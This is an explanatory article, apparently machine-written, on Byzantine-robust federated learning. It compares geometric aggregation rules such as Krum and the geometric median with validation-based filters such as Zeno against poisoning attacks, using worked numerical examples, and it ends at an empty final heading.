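# Combining geometric and validation-based filtering in Byzantine-robust federated learning

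## Federated learning and clients that send bad updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, such as phone users, hospitals and banks. A central server coordinates the participants, known as clients, which train copies of the model on their own data and send back only the resulting parameters. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri and WeBank for rating the credit of small firms, according to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025).

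The data never leaves the clients, so the server cannot inspect it or observe the training. The server receives only an update from each client, which is a long list of numbers. Byzantine-robust federated learning is the study of how to train a good model when some of these updates are wrong, whether because of malice or a fault.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the algorithm that most later work starts from. Each training round has four steps.

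1. Broadcast: the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model parameters, w.
2. Local training: each chosen client k makes a few passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps that lower the loss (the model's measured error on that data), and ends with parameters w_k.
3. Upload: the client sends w_k, or the change w_k − w, to the server. Either form counts as its update.
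4. Average: the server computes Σ (n_k/n) w_k, where n_k is the number of examples at client k and n is the total over the chosen clients. The result is the model for the next round.

Clients take many local steps between uploads because communication is slow and computing on the device takes little time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 85 per cent accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training, with one exchange per step, needed 99,000. They mention clients that send corrupted updates as a problem for any deployed system but do not address it.

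Bad updates are a serious problem because a single one can move the average to any value. Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients hold equal amounts of data. Four honest clients send the changes (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1) and (1.0, 2.1), which sum to (4.0, 8.0). If the fifth client is also honest and sends (1.0, 2.0), the average is (1.0, 2.0). To make the average (−10, 0) instead, the fifth client multiplies that target by five, subtracts the sum of the other four updates and sends the result, (−54, −8). The five updates then sum to (−50, 0), which gives an average of (−10, 0).

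*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines updates V_1, …, V_n with any fixed non-zero weights λ_i, one client can force the result to equal any vector U by sending (U − Σ λ_i V_i)/λ_n, where the sum runs over the other clients. Adding honest clients doesn't help much. With a thousand clients in the average, the attacker needs to send a number roughly a thousand times its target, but a large number is as easy to send as a small one. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing the other updates, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need that precision.

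### Byzantine clients and the breakdown point

A Byzantine client is one that may send any update. It may simply be faulty, and Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and badly distributed data among the causes. It may also be controlled by a deliberate attacker, who can tamper with the training data and then train normally (data poisoning) or alter the update itself (model poisoning). Researchers normally assume that the server is honest.

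The compromised fraction, b, is the share of all clients that are Byzantine. With b = 0.3, 300 clients out of 1,000 may send anything. The server samples only some of the clients in each round, so the Byzantine share varies between rounds. In one experiment in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026), the server samples 20 of 1,000 clients per round for 1,500 rounds. By simple counting, about 1.6 per cent of such samples have a Byzantine majority at b = 0.3, or an expected 24 or so rounds during training, even though honest clients outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one overall.

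Sampling more clients per round solves this problem. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) derive a sufficient sample size in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Sampling ln(T/(1 − p))/D clients per round is enough to keep the Byzantine share at or below a level q (between b and one half) in all T rounds with probability p, where D = q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) measures how far q is from b. For b = 0.3, q just under one half, T = 1,500 and p = 0.99, the formula gives roughly 140 clients per round, seven times the sample in the experiment above.

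In statistics, the breakdown point of a rule like the average is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far. For the average of n inputs, that fraction is 1/n, which is close to zero when n is large. The median has a much higher breakdown point. The honest clients in the example sent 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for the first parameter. If the fifth client sends one million, the average becomes 200,000.8, but the median stays at 1.0. It would take three corrupted values out of five to move the median arbitrarily far. The geometric median, which extends the median to whole vectors, has a breakdown point of 0.5, as Mai and colleagues note. Robust aggregation rules are rules that replace the average and that a minority of bad updates cannot move without limit.

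A high breakdown point only rules out unlimited damage. A minority of clients can still move the result a little each round, and the breakdown point does not measure how much damage this can do.

### What attackers want and what they know

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging, from targeted attacks, which spoil one task and leave the rest alone. For example, a digit classifier under a targeted attack might read 7 as 1 but classify other digits correctly. A backdoor is narrower still, because the model behaves normally unless an input contains a feature that the attacker chose in advance, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit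 sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) argue in *A Little Is Enough* that untargeted attacks are the less interesting of the two kinds they study, because the server operator can see accuracy collapse and respond, for instance by blocking groups of clients and watching the effect. A backdoor does not cause this collapse. Most experiments on robust aggregation nevertheless measure overall accuracy, and a high score does not show whether the model contains a backdoor.

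Attackers also differ in what they know. A compromised client has at least its own data and the current global model, which the server sends it in every round it joins. A better-informed attacker also sees other clients' updates, by eavesdropping or by pooling what several compromised clients hold. The best-informed attacker also knows the defence and can design an update that it will accept, which is called an adaptive attack. Not knowing the defence does not always hinder an attacker much. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule assumes one and optimises against it.

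*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats collusion as the main measure of an attacker's capacity, because clients that agree on one strategy do more harm than the same number pursuing separate ones. In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many clients and so raises b without recruiting anyone else.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's rule and all the honest updates, and that the Byzantine clients cooperate fully. This is pessimistic, but a guarantee that holds under these assumptions also holds against every weaker attacker. Experiments show only that a defence survives the attacks it was tested against, and the tests in this field rely heavily on four attacks.

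- Gaussian noise: the client skips training and sends a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Sign flipping: the client trains honestly, then multiplies its update by a negative number, so that the update pushes the model the wrong way.
- Label flipping: the client trains by the normal procedure on data with wrong labels, for example with every image of class c marked as class c + 1.
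- Small coordinated shifts: the compromised clients estimate the mean and the standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, and all send the same value, displaced from the mean by little enough that it stays within the honest spread.

The first three attacks require no knowledge of other clients. They are old and fairly crude, but *SoK* still includes them, as does the benchmark in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026). Zhang and colleagues judge that robust statistics handle noise and sign flipping effectively. Label flipping is subtler because the update comes from real training and roughly resembles an honest one.

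Baruch and colleagues introduced the small-shift attack, which degraded a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 per cent with only 20 per cent of the participants compromised. Accounts differ on how much the attacker must know. Zhang and colleagues place it among the attacks that rely on the honest updates. Baruch and colleagues present it as needing only the compromised participants' data, provided this data is representative of everyone's, which is often not the case in federated learning.

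### Why honest clients disagree

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples are effectively a random draw from one common pool. Real clients' data is usually non-IID. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and a hospital sees the patients of its own district. Non-IID data makes training harder even without an attacker. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label and divided it among 100 clients so that most held only two different digits. With one choice of settings, their network took 20 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy when the data was shuffled and 229 rounds when it was sorted.

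Giving each client only two digits is an extreme split, and researchers wanted to control how uneven the split was. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, use the Dirichlet distribution, where each draw is a list of proportions that add up to one. They make a separate draw for each client and fill its dataset with images of each class in those proportions. A single parameter, the concentration α, controls how uneven the proportions are. Clients approach the same mix of classes as α grows without limit, and each ends up with a single class as α approaches zero. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached only 30.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0 per cent for training on pooled data.

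Mai and colleagues set α to 0.1 and 0.3, with 0.1 giving the more uneven data. How uneven the data is at a given α depends on the convention a paper uses. In *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), α applies to each class separately. With ten classes, the chance that two random examples from the same client share a class is then (α + 1)/(10α + 1) on average. This is 55 per cent at 0.1 and about 33 per cent at 0.3, compared with 10 per cent for perfectly even data. Hsu and colleagues instead divide α among the classes, so each of ten equal classes gets a tenth of it, and the chance at 0.1 is about 92 per cent.

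When clients hold different data, a defence cannot assume that honest updates look alike. A client that holds only images of 3s and 7s lowers its own loss by making the model more likely to answer 3 or 7, whatever the image. A client that holds only 0s and 1s moves the same parameters in another direction. Both follow the protocol, but their updates may lie far apart and point in different directions. Longer local training widens the gap, since each client moves further towards the model that suits its own data before the server averages the updates. A client with rare data may therefore look more suspicious than a careful attacker. A filter that rejects its update makes a false rejection, meaning that it discards an honest update, quite possibly the only one with information about a rare class.

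A theoretical result from Allouah and colleagues also supports this. They bound the error that remains when the server uses a robust aggregation rule, and one term in the bound does not shrink with more training rounds. That term is proportional to the largest Byzantine share the rule must tolerate in a sample, multiplied by (σ²/K + ζ²). Here σ² is the random noise in each client's training steps, K is the number of local steps, and ζ² is the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient (the direction in which its loss rises fastest) and the average gradient of all honest clients. More local steps can reduce the noise if the step sizes are right, but nothing in the expression reduces ζ², which measures only the disagreement between honest clients.

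The experiments of Mai and colleagues are consistent with this. With the geometric median as the only selection rule, going from no compromised clients to b = 0.3 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.0 percentage points at α = 0.1 and 7.7 points at α = 0.3. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.8 points, respectively. These are averages of three runs, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, though the direction is the same on both datasets.

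### Two questions about an update

The server has the updates, the current model and perhaps a little trusted data of its own. It can check whether each update resembles the others and, if it has trusted data, whether the update improves the model's performance on that data.

A geometric filter measures distances, angles or lengths, and rejects or down-weights updates that are too far from the rest or from a reference vector. It needs no data, but if it compares clients only with one another, most of them must be honest. It works best when honest clients send similar updates. A validation filter measures how an update changes the loss or error on trusted examples, known as validation data. It can evaluate an update regardless of how many others resemble it, but it is only as reliable as those examples. An update that helps with a class missing from the validation data may look useless, and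 a backdoor may look harmless if the data doesn't contain its trigger.

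## Filtering updates by their geometry

A geometric filter treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per model parameter. Some rules select one or more of these points and discard the others. Other rules compute a robust centre, which need not coincide with any update. If an honest client has unusual data, a selection rule either uses its update in full or ignores it, while a robust centre usually moves a little towards it.

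Below, n is the number of updates in a round and f is the assumed number of Byzantine updates among them. Setting f = bn assumes that each round has the same Byzantine fraction, b, as the whole population.

### Rules that select updates

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat the obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One client sends an enormous vector, which pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The average of a set of points minimises the sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks the second client's update.

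Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates when it scores a candidate. The score of update V_i is

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²,

where the sum runs over only the n − f − 2 updates closest to V_i. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score. It needs n > 2f + 2, and its running time grows with the square of the number of clients.

Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. The name refers to two procedures. Blanchard and colleagues run Krum, remove the selected update and repeat until they have m updates. The other version needs less computation because it calculates the scores only once and takes the m lowest. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analyse this second version in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

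### Rules that compute a centre

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time, dropping the f largest and f smallest values and averaging the rest. Both are simple, but neither accounts for how parameters vary together.

The geometric median treats the update as a whole. It is the point z that minimises Σ ‖z − w_k‖, the sum of plain distances to the updates w_k. Because the distances are not squared, an update a million units away pulls on z no harder than one a single unit away. No closed formula exists for this point, so servers usually approximate it with the Weiszfeld iteration, which starts from a guess z_0 and repeats

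z_{t+1} = Σ (w_k / ‖w_k − z_t‖) / Σ (1 / ‖w_k − z_t‖).

Each step is a weighted average in which distant updates count for less. The division fails if z_t equals one of the updates, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a numerically stable variant. The paper also uses the weighted-average form to run the iteration through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only averages, not individual updates. Doing so takes about three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. It also requires a weaker threat model, in which corrupted devices may send bad parameters but must follow the aggregation protocol.

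### Angles and lengths

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A filter can compare clients' updates with one another or with a reference, such as the previous aggregate or an update the server computes by training on its own data.

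The cosine doesn't depend on an update's length, so defences often pair it with a limit on the norm, ‖u‖. Norm clipping replaces u with u · min(1, C/‖u‖), which shrinks updates longer than C to length C and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) describe a stricter version that discards updates above the limit.

### The rules on six updates

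This example uses the four honest updates from the earlier one, A = (1.0, 2.0), B = (1.2, 1.8), C = (0.8, 2.1) and D = (1.0, 2.1), and the attacker's update, F = (−54, −8). It adds a fifth honest client with unusual data, which sends E = (−2.0, 1.0). The honest average is now (0.4, 1.8).

With n = 6 and f = 1, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. For A these are 0.01 (to D), 0.05 (to C) and 0.08 (to B), so its score is 0.14. D scores 0.18, C 0.34, B 0.46, E 29.26 and F about 9,015. Krum outputs A because it has the lowest score.

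To find the geometric median, the Weiszfeld iteration can start at the plain average, (−8.67, 0.17). F is 46 units from this point and the honest updates are 7 to 10 units away, so F gets about 4 per cent of the weight instead of a sixth. The first step gives (−1.84, 1.37), and the iteration converges to about (0.88, 2.02).

| Rule | Aggregate | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−8.67, 0.17) | 9.21 |
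| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.63 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.63 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | (0.40, 1.80) | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.90, 1.90) | 0.51 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | (0.20, 1.73) | 0.21 |
| Geometric median | (0.88, 2.02) | 0.53 |
| Average after clipping at C = 2.5 | (−0.08, 1.44) | 0.60 |

Every robust rule removes most of the damage, but most of them also lose much of what E contributed. With m = 5, Multi-Krum recovers the honest average exactly, because F is so extreme that even E looks normal by comparison. Cosine similarity to A is above 0.99 for B, C and D, exactly 0 for E, and −0.57 for F. A server that rejects updates with a similarity at or below zero would therefore discard E along with the attacker's update.

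### The argument behind the rules

These rules rest on a common argument with three premises:

1. Honest updates lie close together.
2. Harmful updates lie away from them.
3. Honest clients are the majority.

If all three hold, the densest region of updates is the honest one, and a rule that stays in or near it is safe.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that the data are IID and that honest updates lie close together. For the proof to hold, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than ‖g‖/η, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and η depends on n and f. For 20 clients of which 6 are Byzantine, η is about 14.4, so the noise in an honest update must be below 7 per cent of the gradient's length. Larger training batches reduce the noise, but the gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the proof only guarantees that training reaches a region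 where the gradient is too small relative to the noise to meet this condition.

Non-IID data breaks this premise even without noise. In an example constructed by Bareilles and colleagues, ten clients each send one number. Four honest clients send 0, three honest clients with different data send −1, and three Byzantine clients send 0.99. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to 0 than the honest minority's, so Multi-Krum with f = 3 and m = 7 keeps the Byzantine clients and rejects the three honest clients at −1. The resulting aggregate is +0.42, while the honest average is −0.43.

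The premise that harmful updates lie outside the honest group fails against the small coordinated shifts that Baruch and colleagues introduced, and it fails worse in high dimensions. If a model has 10,000 parameters, each varying independently between honest clients with standard deviation σ, an honest update is about √10,000 σ = 100σ from the honest mean, and two honest updates are about 141σ apart. Suppose the compromised clients all send the honest mean shifted by 0.3σ in every parameter. Each value is unremarkable on its own, and the whole update is only 30σ from the mean, much closer than a typical honest one. It is about 104σ from each honest update and identical to the other compromised updates, so it gets a better Krum score than any honest update. The shift can still reverse the direction of training if the honest mean is shorter than 30σ, which becomes more likely as the gradient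 shrinks.

An honest majority in the whole population doesn't ensure one in every round, as the earlier sampling example showed, and Krum needs more than a bare majority. With 20 clients per round, its condition n > 2f + 2 allows at most 8 Byzantine updates, but at b = 0.3 about 11 per cent of random samples contain 9 or more. An honest majority also gives less protection when its updates differ widely. If seven honest clients form three small groups with different data, three colluders who send identical updates may be the tightest group in the round.

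### Where the aggregate can end up

Several recent papers examine what a server can guarantee without assuming that honest updates cluster tightly. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević et al., 2026) studies validity conditions, which specify where the aggregate must lie regardless of what the Byzantine clients send.

The classical condition, convex validity, requires the aggregate to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between its points. Any n − f of the updates could be the honest ones, so the server has to find a point that lies in the hull of every group of that size. These hulls are guaranteed to share a point only if f < n/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. For a small model with 10,000 parameters, the server would need more than 10,001 clients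 to tolerate a single Byzantine one.

Cambus and colleagues replace the hull with the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. Requiring the aggregate to lie inside this ball is still subject to limits that depend on the dimension, so they only require it to lie within c times the ball's radius of its centre. This is possible whenever most clients are honest. Their rule achieves c < √2, but it must compute a ball for every group of n − f updates, which means 38,760 balls for 20 clients and f = 6.

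The geometric median takes much less computation and satisfies the condition with c = 2(n − f)/(n − 2f). This factor is 3.5 at b = 0.3 and grows without limit as b approaches one half. It also appears in the older robustness bound that Pillutla and colleagues use.

The six updates above show how weak such a guarantee can be. The smallest ball around the five honest updates has its centre at (−0.4, 1.4) and a radius of 1.65. Without E, the radius would be 0.25. For n = 6 and f = 1, c is 2.5, so the geometric median is only guaranteed to lie within 4.1 of the centre. That range includes (−0.4, −1.8), which is the honest average with its sign reversed. The actual geometric median was far better, but the bound covers the worst case, which is much worse when one honest client has unusual data.

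### How large the error must be

Other work measures the error relative to the spread of the honest updates, which makes it possible to track the error through training. An aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average never exceeds κ times the honest variance (the mean squared distance of honest updates from their average). Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f).

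Bareilles and colleagues define the coefficient as the smallest κ that works for a given rule and bound it for Krum and Multi-Krum. Putting 20 clients into their formulas gives these ranges:

| Rule | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | at least 0.13 | at least 0.75 |
| Krum | 1.0 to 6.6 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.5 to 2.6 | 3.0 to 7.8 |

They present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related guarantee for a slightly altered version. Multi-Krum's upper bound is lower than Krum's at both values of b, but the two rules' ranges overlap, so this does not prove that Multi-Krum is safer in the worst case. The stronger argument for Multi-Krum is that it usually does better than Krum in experiments.

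The coefficient κ matters because it limits how far training can reduce the error. Allouah and colleagues (2023) show that when clients send exact gradients, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss falls to at most 4κG², plus a term that vanishes with more training. G² is an upper limit on ζ², the earlier measure of disagreement between honest clients. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G². The coefficient they derive for the trimmed mean approaches zero as f/n does, but those for Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median do not. To fix this, they propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, before the robust rule runs. This reduces the error of Krum and the two medians to the optimal order.

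Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow the disagreement between honest clients to grow with the gradient, so that its mean square is at most G² + B²‖∇F‖², where ∇F is the average honest gradient. The error floor is then proportional to

κG² / (1 − κB²),

with a second term, κσ²/(1 − κB²), for the random noise σ² in each client's gradient. Local momentum removes the noise term. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out random variation but leaves the effect of different data untouched. The formula breaks down once κB² reaches 1. At b = 0.3, even a rule with the best conceivable κ of 0.75 reaches that point when B² is about 1.33.

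Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so the formula cannot be improved for the whole class of rules with a given κ. The proof uses an aggregation rule built to make the largest permitted error in every round, but a particular rule such as the geometric median may do better. Their experiments, which used MNIST (handwritten digits) and 17 clients, broadly agreed with the theory. Momentum helped when gradients were noisy. With very uneven data, a gap remained between every robust rule and an average over the honest clients alone, even when nobody attacked.

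### SpectralKrum and uneven data

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make Krum work when honest clients send dissimilar updates. It builds on the observation that the aggregates of successive rounds tend to stay close to a space of far fewer dimensions than the model has.

1. The server keeps the last 50 aggregates and finds the main directions in which they vary, using principal component analysis.
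2. It projects each new update onto these directions and keeps the n − f − 2 updates with the best Krum scores in the smaller space.
3. It measures how much of each remaining update lies outside that space and discards those above a threshold, the 98th percentile of the same quantity for past aggregates.
4. It averages the updates that are left.

The server needs no data of its own. Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and α = 0.1, sampling ten clients per round. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds. The attack columns are for runs with two attackers. In the last column, the attackers estimate the main directions and shape their updates to look normal along those directions.

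| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | Attack on the main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 45.2 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 39.6 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 49.7 |

Without an attack, Krum gives about half the accuracy of averaging several clients' updates. It chooses a single client's update in each round, and with such uneven data, one client has seen only a few classes. Rejecting honest updates did far more harm here than any of the attacks.

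SpectralKrum improves on Krum by a wide margin, but Multi-Krum beats it in every column. Against attacks that target the main directions, it was 1.2 points behind Multi-Krum on the one shown here and level on another that slowly drifts the stored aggregates, at 47.5 per cent for both. Tripathi and colleagues nonetheless write that it matches or exceeds Multi-Krum against such attacks. Aggregation took about 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum. Honest updates may exceed the threshold as well as malicious ones, because it comes from past aggregates, which vary less than individual updates do.

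The geometric median did best in three columns and lost 18 points in the fourth, so the best rule depends on the attack. Small differences in the table deserve little weight. SpectralKrum scored five points higher under sign flipping than with no attack, which suggests considerable variation between runs. The experiments also cover only one dataset and one small network.

SpectralKrum was least effective against label flipping. Tripathi and colleagues explain that these updates can stay within the main directions, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect.

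### Distance does not measure harm

Better distance measures would not remove this difficulty, because a model's performance depends on which parameters change as well as on how far they move. Suppose the loss near the best model is 50x² + 0.5y², where x and y are the deviations of two parameters from their best values. Moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving y by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005, even though the two resulting models are equally far from the best one. Reordering the hidden units of a neural network can also move its parameter vector a long way without changing any predictions.

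Wang and colleagues point out that angles and norms each condense all of a model's parameters into one number, so very different models can get the same score. An attacker who knows the measure can look for a harmful model among those with an acceptable score.

An aggregate that lies among the honest updates can still move the model the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-parameter example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine gradients, −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which is one of the honest gradients and only 0.2 from their average of 0.1. But its sign is opposite to that of the average, so the server's step raises the honest clients' average loss.

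Backdoors are even harder to filter out, because a compromised client can train on its ordinary data plus some images with a trigger, and the resulting update may be short and point in nearly the same direction as honest updates. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that no defence based on aggregation alone can fully neutralise a well-made backdoor. In their experiments, the geometric median reached 57.5 per cent accuracy under a backdoor attack and 57.8 per cent without one. These figures do not show whether the attack worked, because overall accuracy does not reveal a backdoor.

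## Filtering updates by testing them on validation data

In its basic form, a validation filter computes

L(w) − L(w + Δ),

where w is the current model, Δ the change a client proposes and L the average loss on the validation data. This fall in validation loss is positive if the update helps on these examples. Krum and the geometric median need an honest majority, but this test can pick out one good update among nineteen bad ones. It also takes account of which parameters an update changes, which distance ignores.

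### Zeno's score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, subtract a penalty for long updates. Their score is

S(Δ) = L(w) − L(w + Δ) − ρ‖Δ‖²,

where ρ sets the size of the penalty. They reason that a short update does less harm if it turns out to be bad, and that honest updates can cancel it more easily. In the original formula, clients send gradients g and the server takes the step Δ = −γg, where γ is the step size. The penalty there applies to ‖g‖², so the original ρ is γ² times the one used here.

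In each round, the server draws a small validation sample after receiving all the updates, so no client can tailor its update to the sample. It scores every update on the sample, discards a set number with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It must discard at least as many updates as there are faulty clients, but these clients can be a majority, and in principle only one client needs to be honest.

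Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and only four validation examples per round. When 12 clients reversed the signs of their gradients, plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median and Krum all diverged, and only Zeno did not. This is partly because the median and Krum aren't designed for a Byzantine majority. With eight such clients, plain averaging also did well, so that experiment was a weak test of any defence. Reversing a gradient doesn't change its size, so the eight reversed gradients cancel eight honest ones and leave four pointing the right way.

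### The first-order version

Zeno has to run the model on the validation examples again for every update. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, avoid this by approximating the loss near the current model. For a small Δ,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ⟨∇L(w), Δ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Substituting this into Zeno's score gives

S(Δ) ≈ −⟨∇L(w), Δ⟩ − ρ‖Δ‖².

The server now computes the validation gradient once, and scoring each update takes only an inner product and a norm. The approximation ignores curvature, but if the gradient changes by at most C per unit of distance, its error is at most (C/2)‖Δ‖², so a penalty with ρ ≥ C/2 ensures that the score never exceeds the true fall in loss.

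The loss 50x² + 0.5y² from the earlier example can serve as the validation loss. At x = 0.1 and y = 1, the loss is 1 and its gradient is (10, 1). The scores below use ρ = 1.

| Update | Fall in loss | Zeno's score | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (−0.05, −0.1) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| B = (0.05, −0.1) | −0.53 | −0.54 | −0.41 |
| C = (−0.3, −0.1) | −1.41 | −1.51 | 3.00 |

A and B have the same norm, so a norm limit cannot separate them, but both scores do. C starts in a good direction but overshoots and more than doubles the loss. It still gets the best first-order score. A penalty of ρ = 50 is large enough to prevent this, but it would also give A a slightly negative score.

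Zeno++ handles overshooting by rescaling every update to the length of the server's own step, γ‖∇L(w)‖. With γ = 0.005, C shrinks to about (−0.048, −0.016) and lowers the loss by 0.38.

Rescaling also makes the penalty the same for every update, so the test depends only on direction. Zeno++ accepts an update if its score is at least −γε, where ε sets how lenient the test is. This is equivalent to requiring that the cosine similarity between the update and −∇L(w) be at least

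ργ − ε/‖∇L(w)‖².

With the settings Xie and colleagues use, this threshold is 0.02 − 0.1/‖∇L(w)‖². For a validation gradient of length 1, it is −0.08, so an update perpendicular to the server's step passes. For a gradient shorter than about 0.31, every update passes, even one pointing directly against the server's step, although rescaling keeps the resulting steps short. Like FLTrust, which the next section covers, Zeno++ is therefore a geometric filter whose reference direction comes from validation data.

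Zeno++ is designed for asynchronous training, where the server applies each update as it arrives instead of waiting for a full round. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, it still made progress when eight of them sent reversed gradients ten times the normal length. It also rejected about half of the honest updates, even though the data were IID. Xie and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for security. Kardam, the earlier asynchronous defence they compared it with, rejected nearly 99 per cent.

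### Loss or error rate

A server can also measure the error rate, the share of validation examples that the model gets wrong. The defences ERR and LFR, covered in a later section, differ in whether they use the error rate or the loss. The error rate is easy to interpret, and no single example can change it by more than 1/N, where N is the number of examples. However, it often misses small improvements. If an update raises the probability of the correct class from 0.2 to 0.4 on every example, the loss falls by 0.69 (ln 2), but the error rate may not change. The error rate also has no useful gradient, so the shortcut in Zeno++ only works with a loss.

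The usual loss for classification is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. It responds to every change in p but has no upper limit. An example with p = 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, as much as 87 examples with p = 0.9. A few mislabelled validation examples can therefore dominate the score and make an update look harmful because it makes the model more confident in the right answers. Capping the loss of each example would limit this problem.

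### A threshold or a fixed share

Zeno discards a fixed number of updates, while Zeno++ compares each update with a threshold. An asynchronous server has no group of updates to rank, so it needs a threshold. A server that works in rounds can use either method.

A fixed number is easy to set if the server knows how many clients are compromised, but it usually doesn't. The server discards honest updates if the number is too high and must let some attackers through if it is too low. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues varied the number in *Trial and Trust* (2025), using heart recordings from five hospitals, each acting as one client. The table shows how well the model detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, measured as the square root of the product of sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy recordings it classifies correctly). A perfect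 score is 1.

| Attack | Attackers | Zeno discards 2 | Discards 3 | Discards 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.860 |
| Label flipping | 3 | 0.014 | 0.950 | 0.735 |
| Random gradients | 3 | 0.163 | 0.954 | 0.824 |
| Honest average times −0.5 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| Small coordinated shifts | 2 | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.930 |

As expected, discarding two updates failed against three attackers. The last two rows are harder to explain, because discarding three updates worked against four attackers, while discarding two failed against two attackers when it should have been enough. Sampling noise or the attack's resemblance to honest updates might explain that failure. Molodtsov and colleagues had Zeno discard two updates in the main comparison with their own methods, so it ran outside its stated conditions in most of those attacks.

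A threshold adapts to the number of bad updates in a round, but its right value depends on how uneven the clients' data are and on the stage of training. A threshold can also stop training by rejecting every update. Mai and colleagues tested a filter that requires a cosine similarity of at least zero with the server's descent direction. In some of their runs with extra training on server data, this filter eventually rejected the updates of all sampled clients, and learning stopped. Their loss-based filter avoided this because it always discards the lowest-scoring half of the updates and keeps the rest. However, a filter that keeps a fixed share of updates admits bad ones when every update in the round is bad.

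### Testing an update alone or as part of the aggregate

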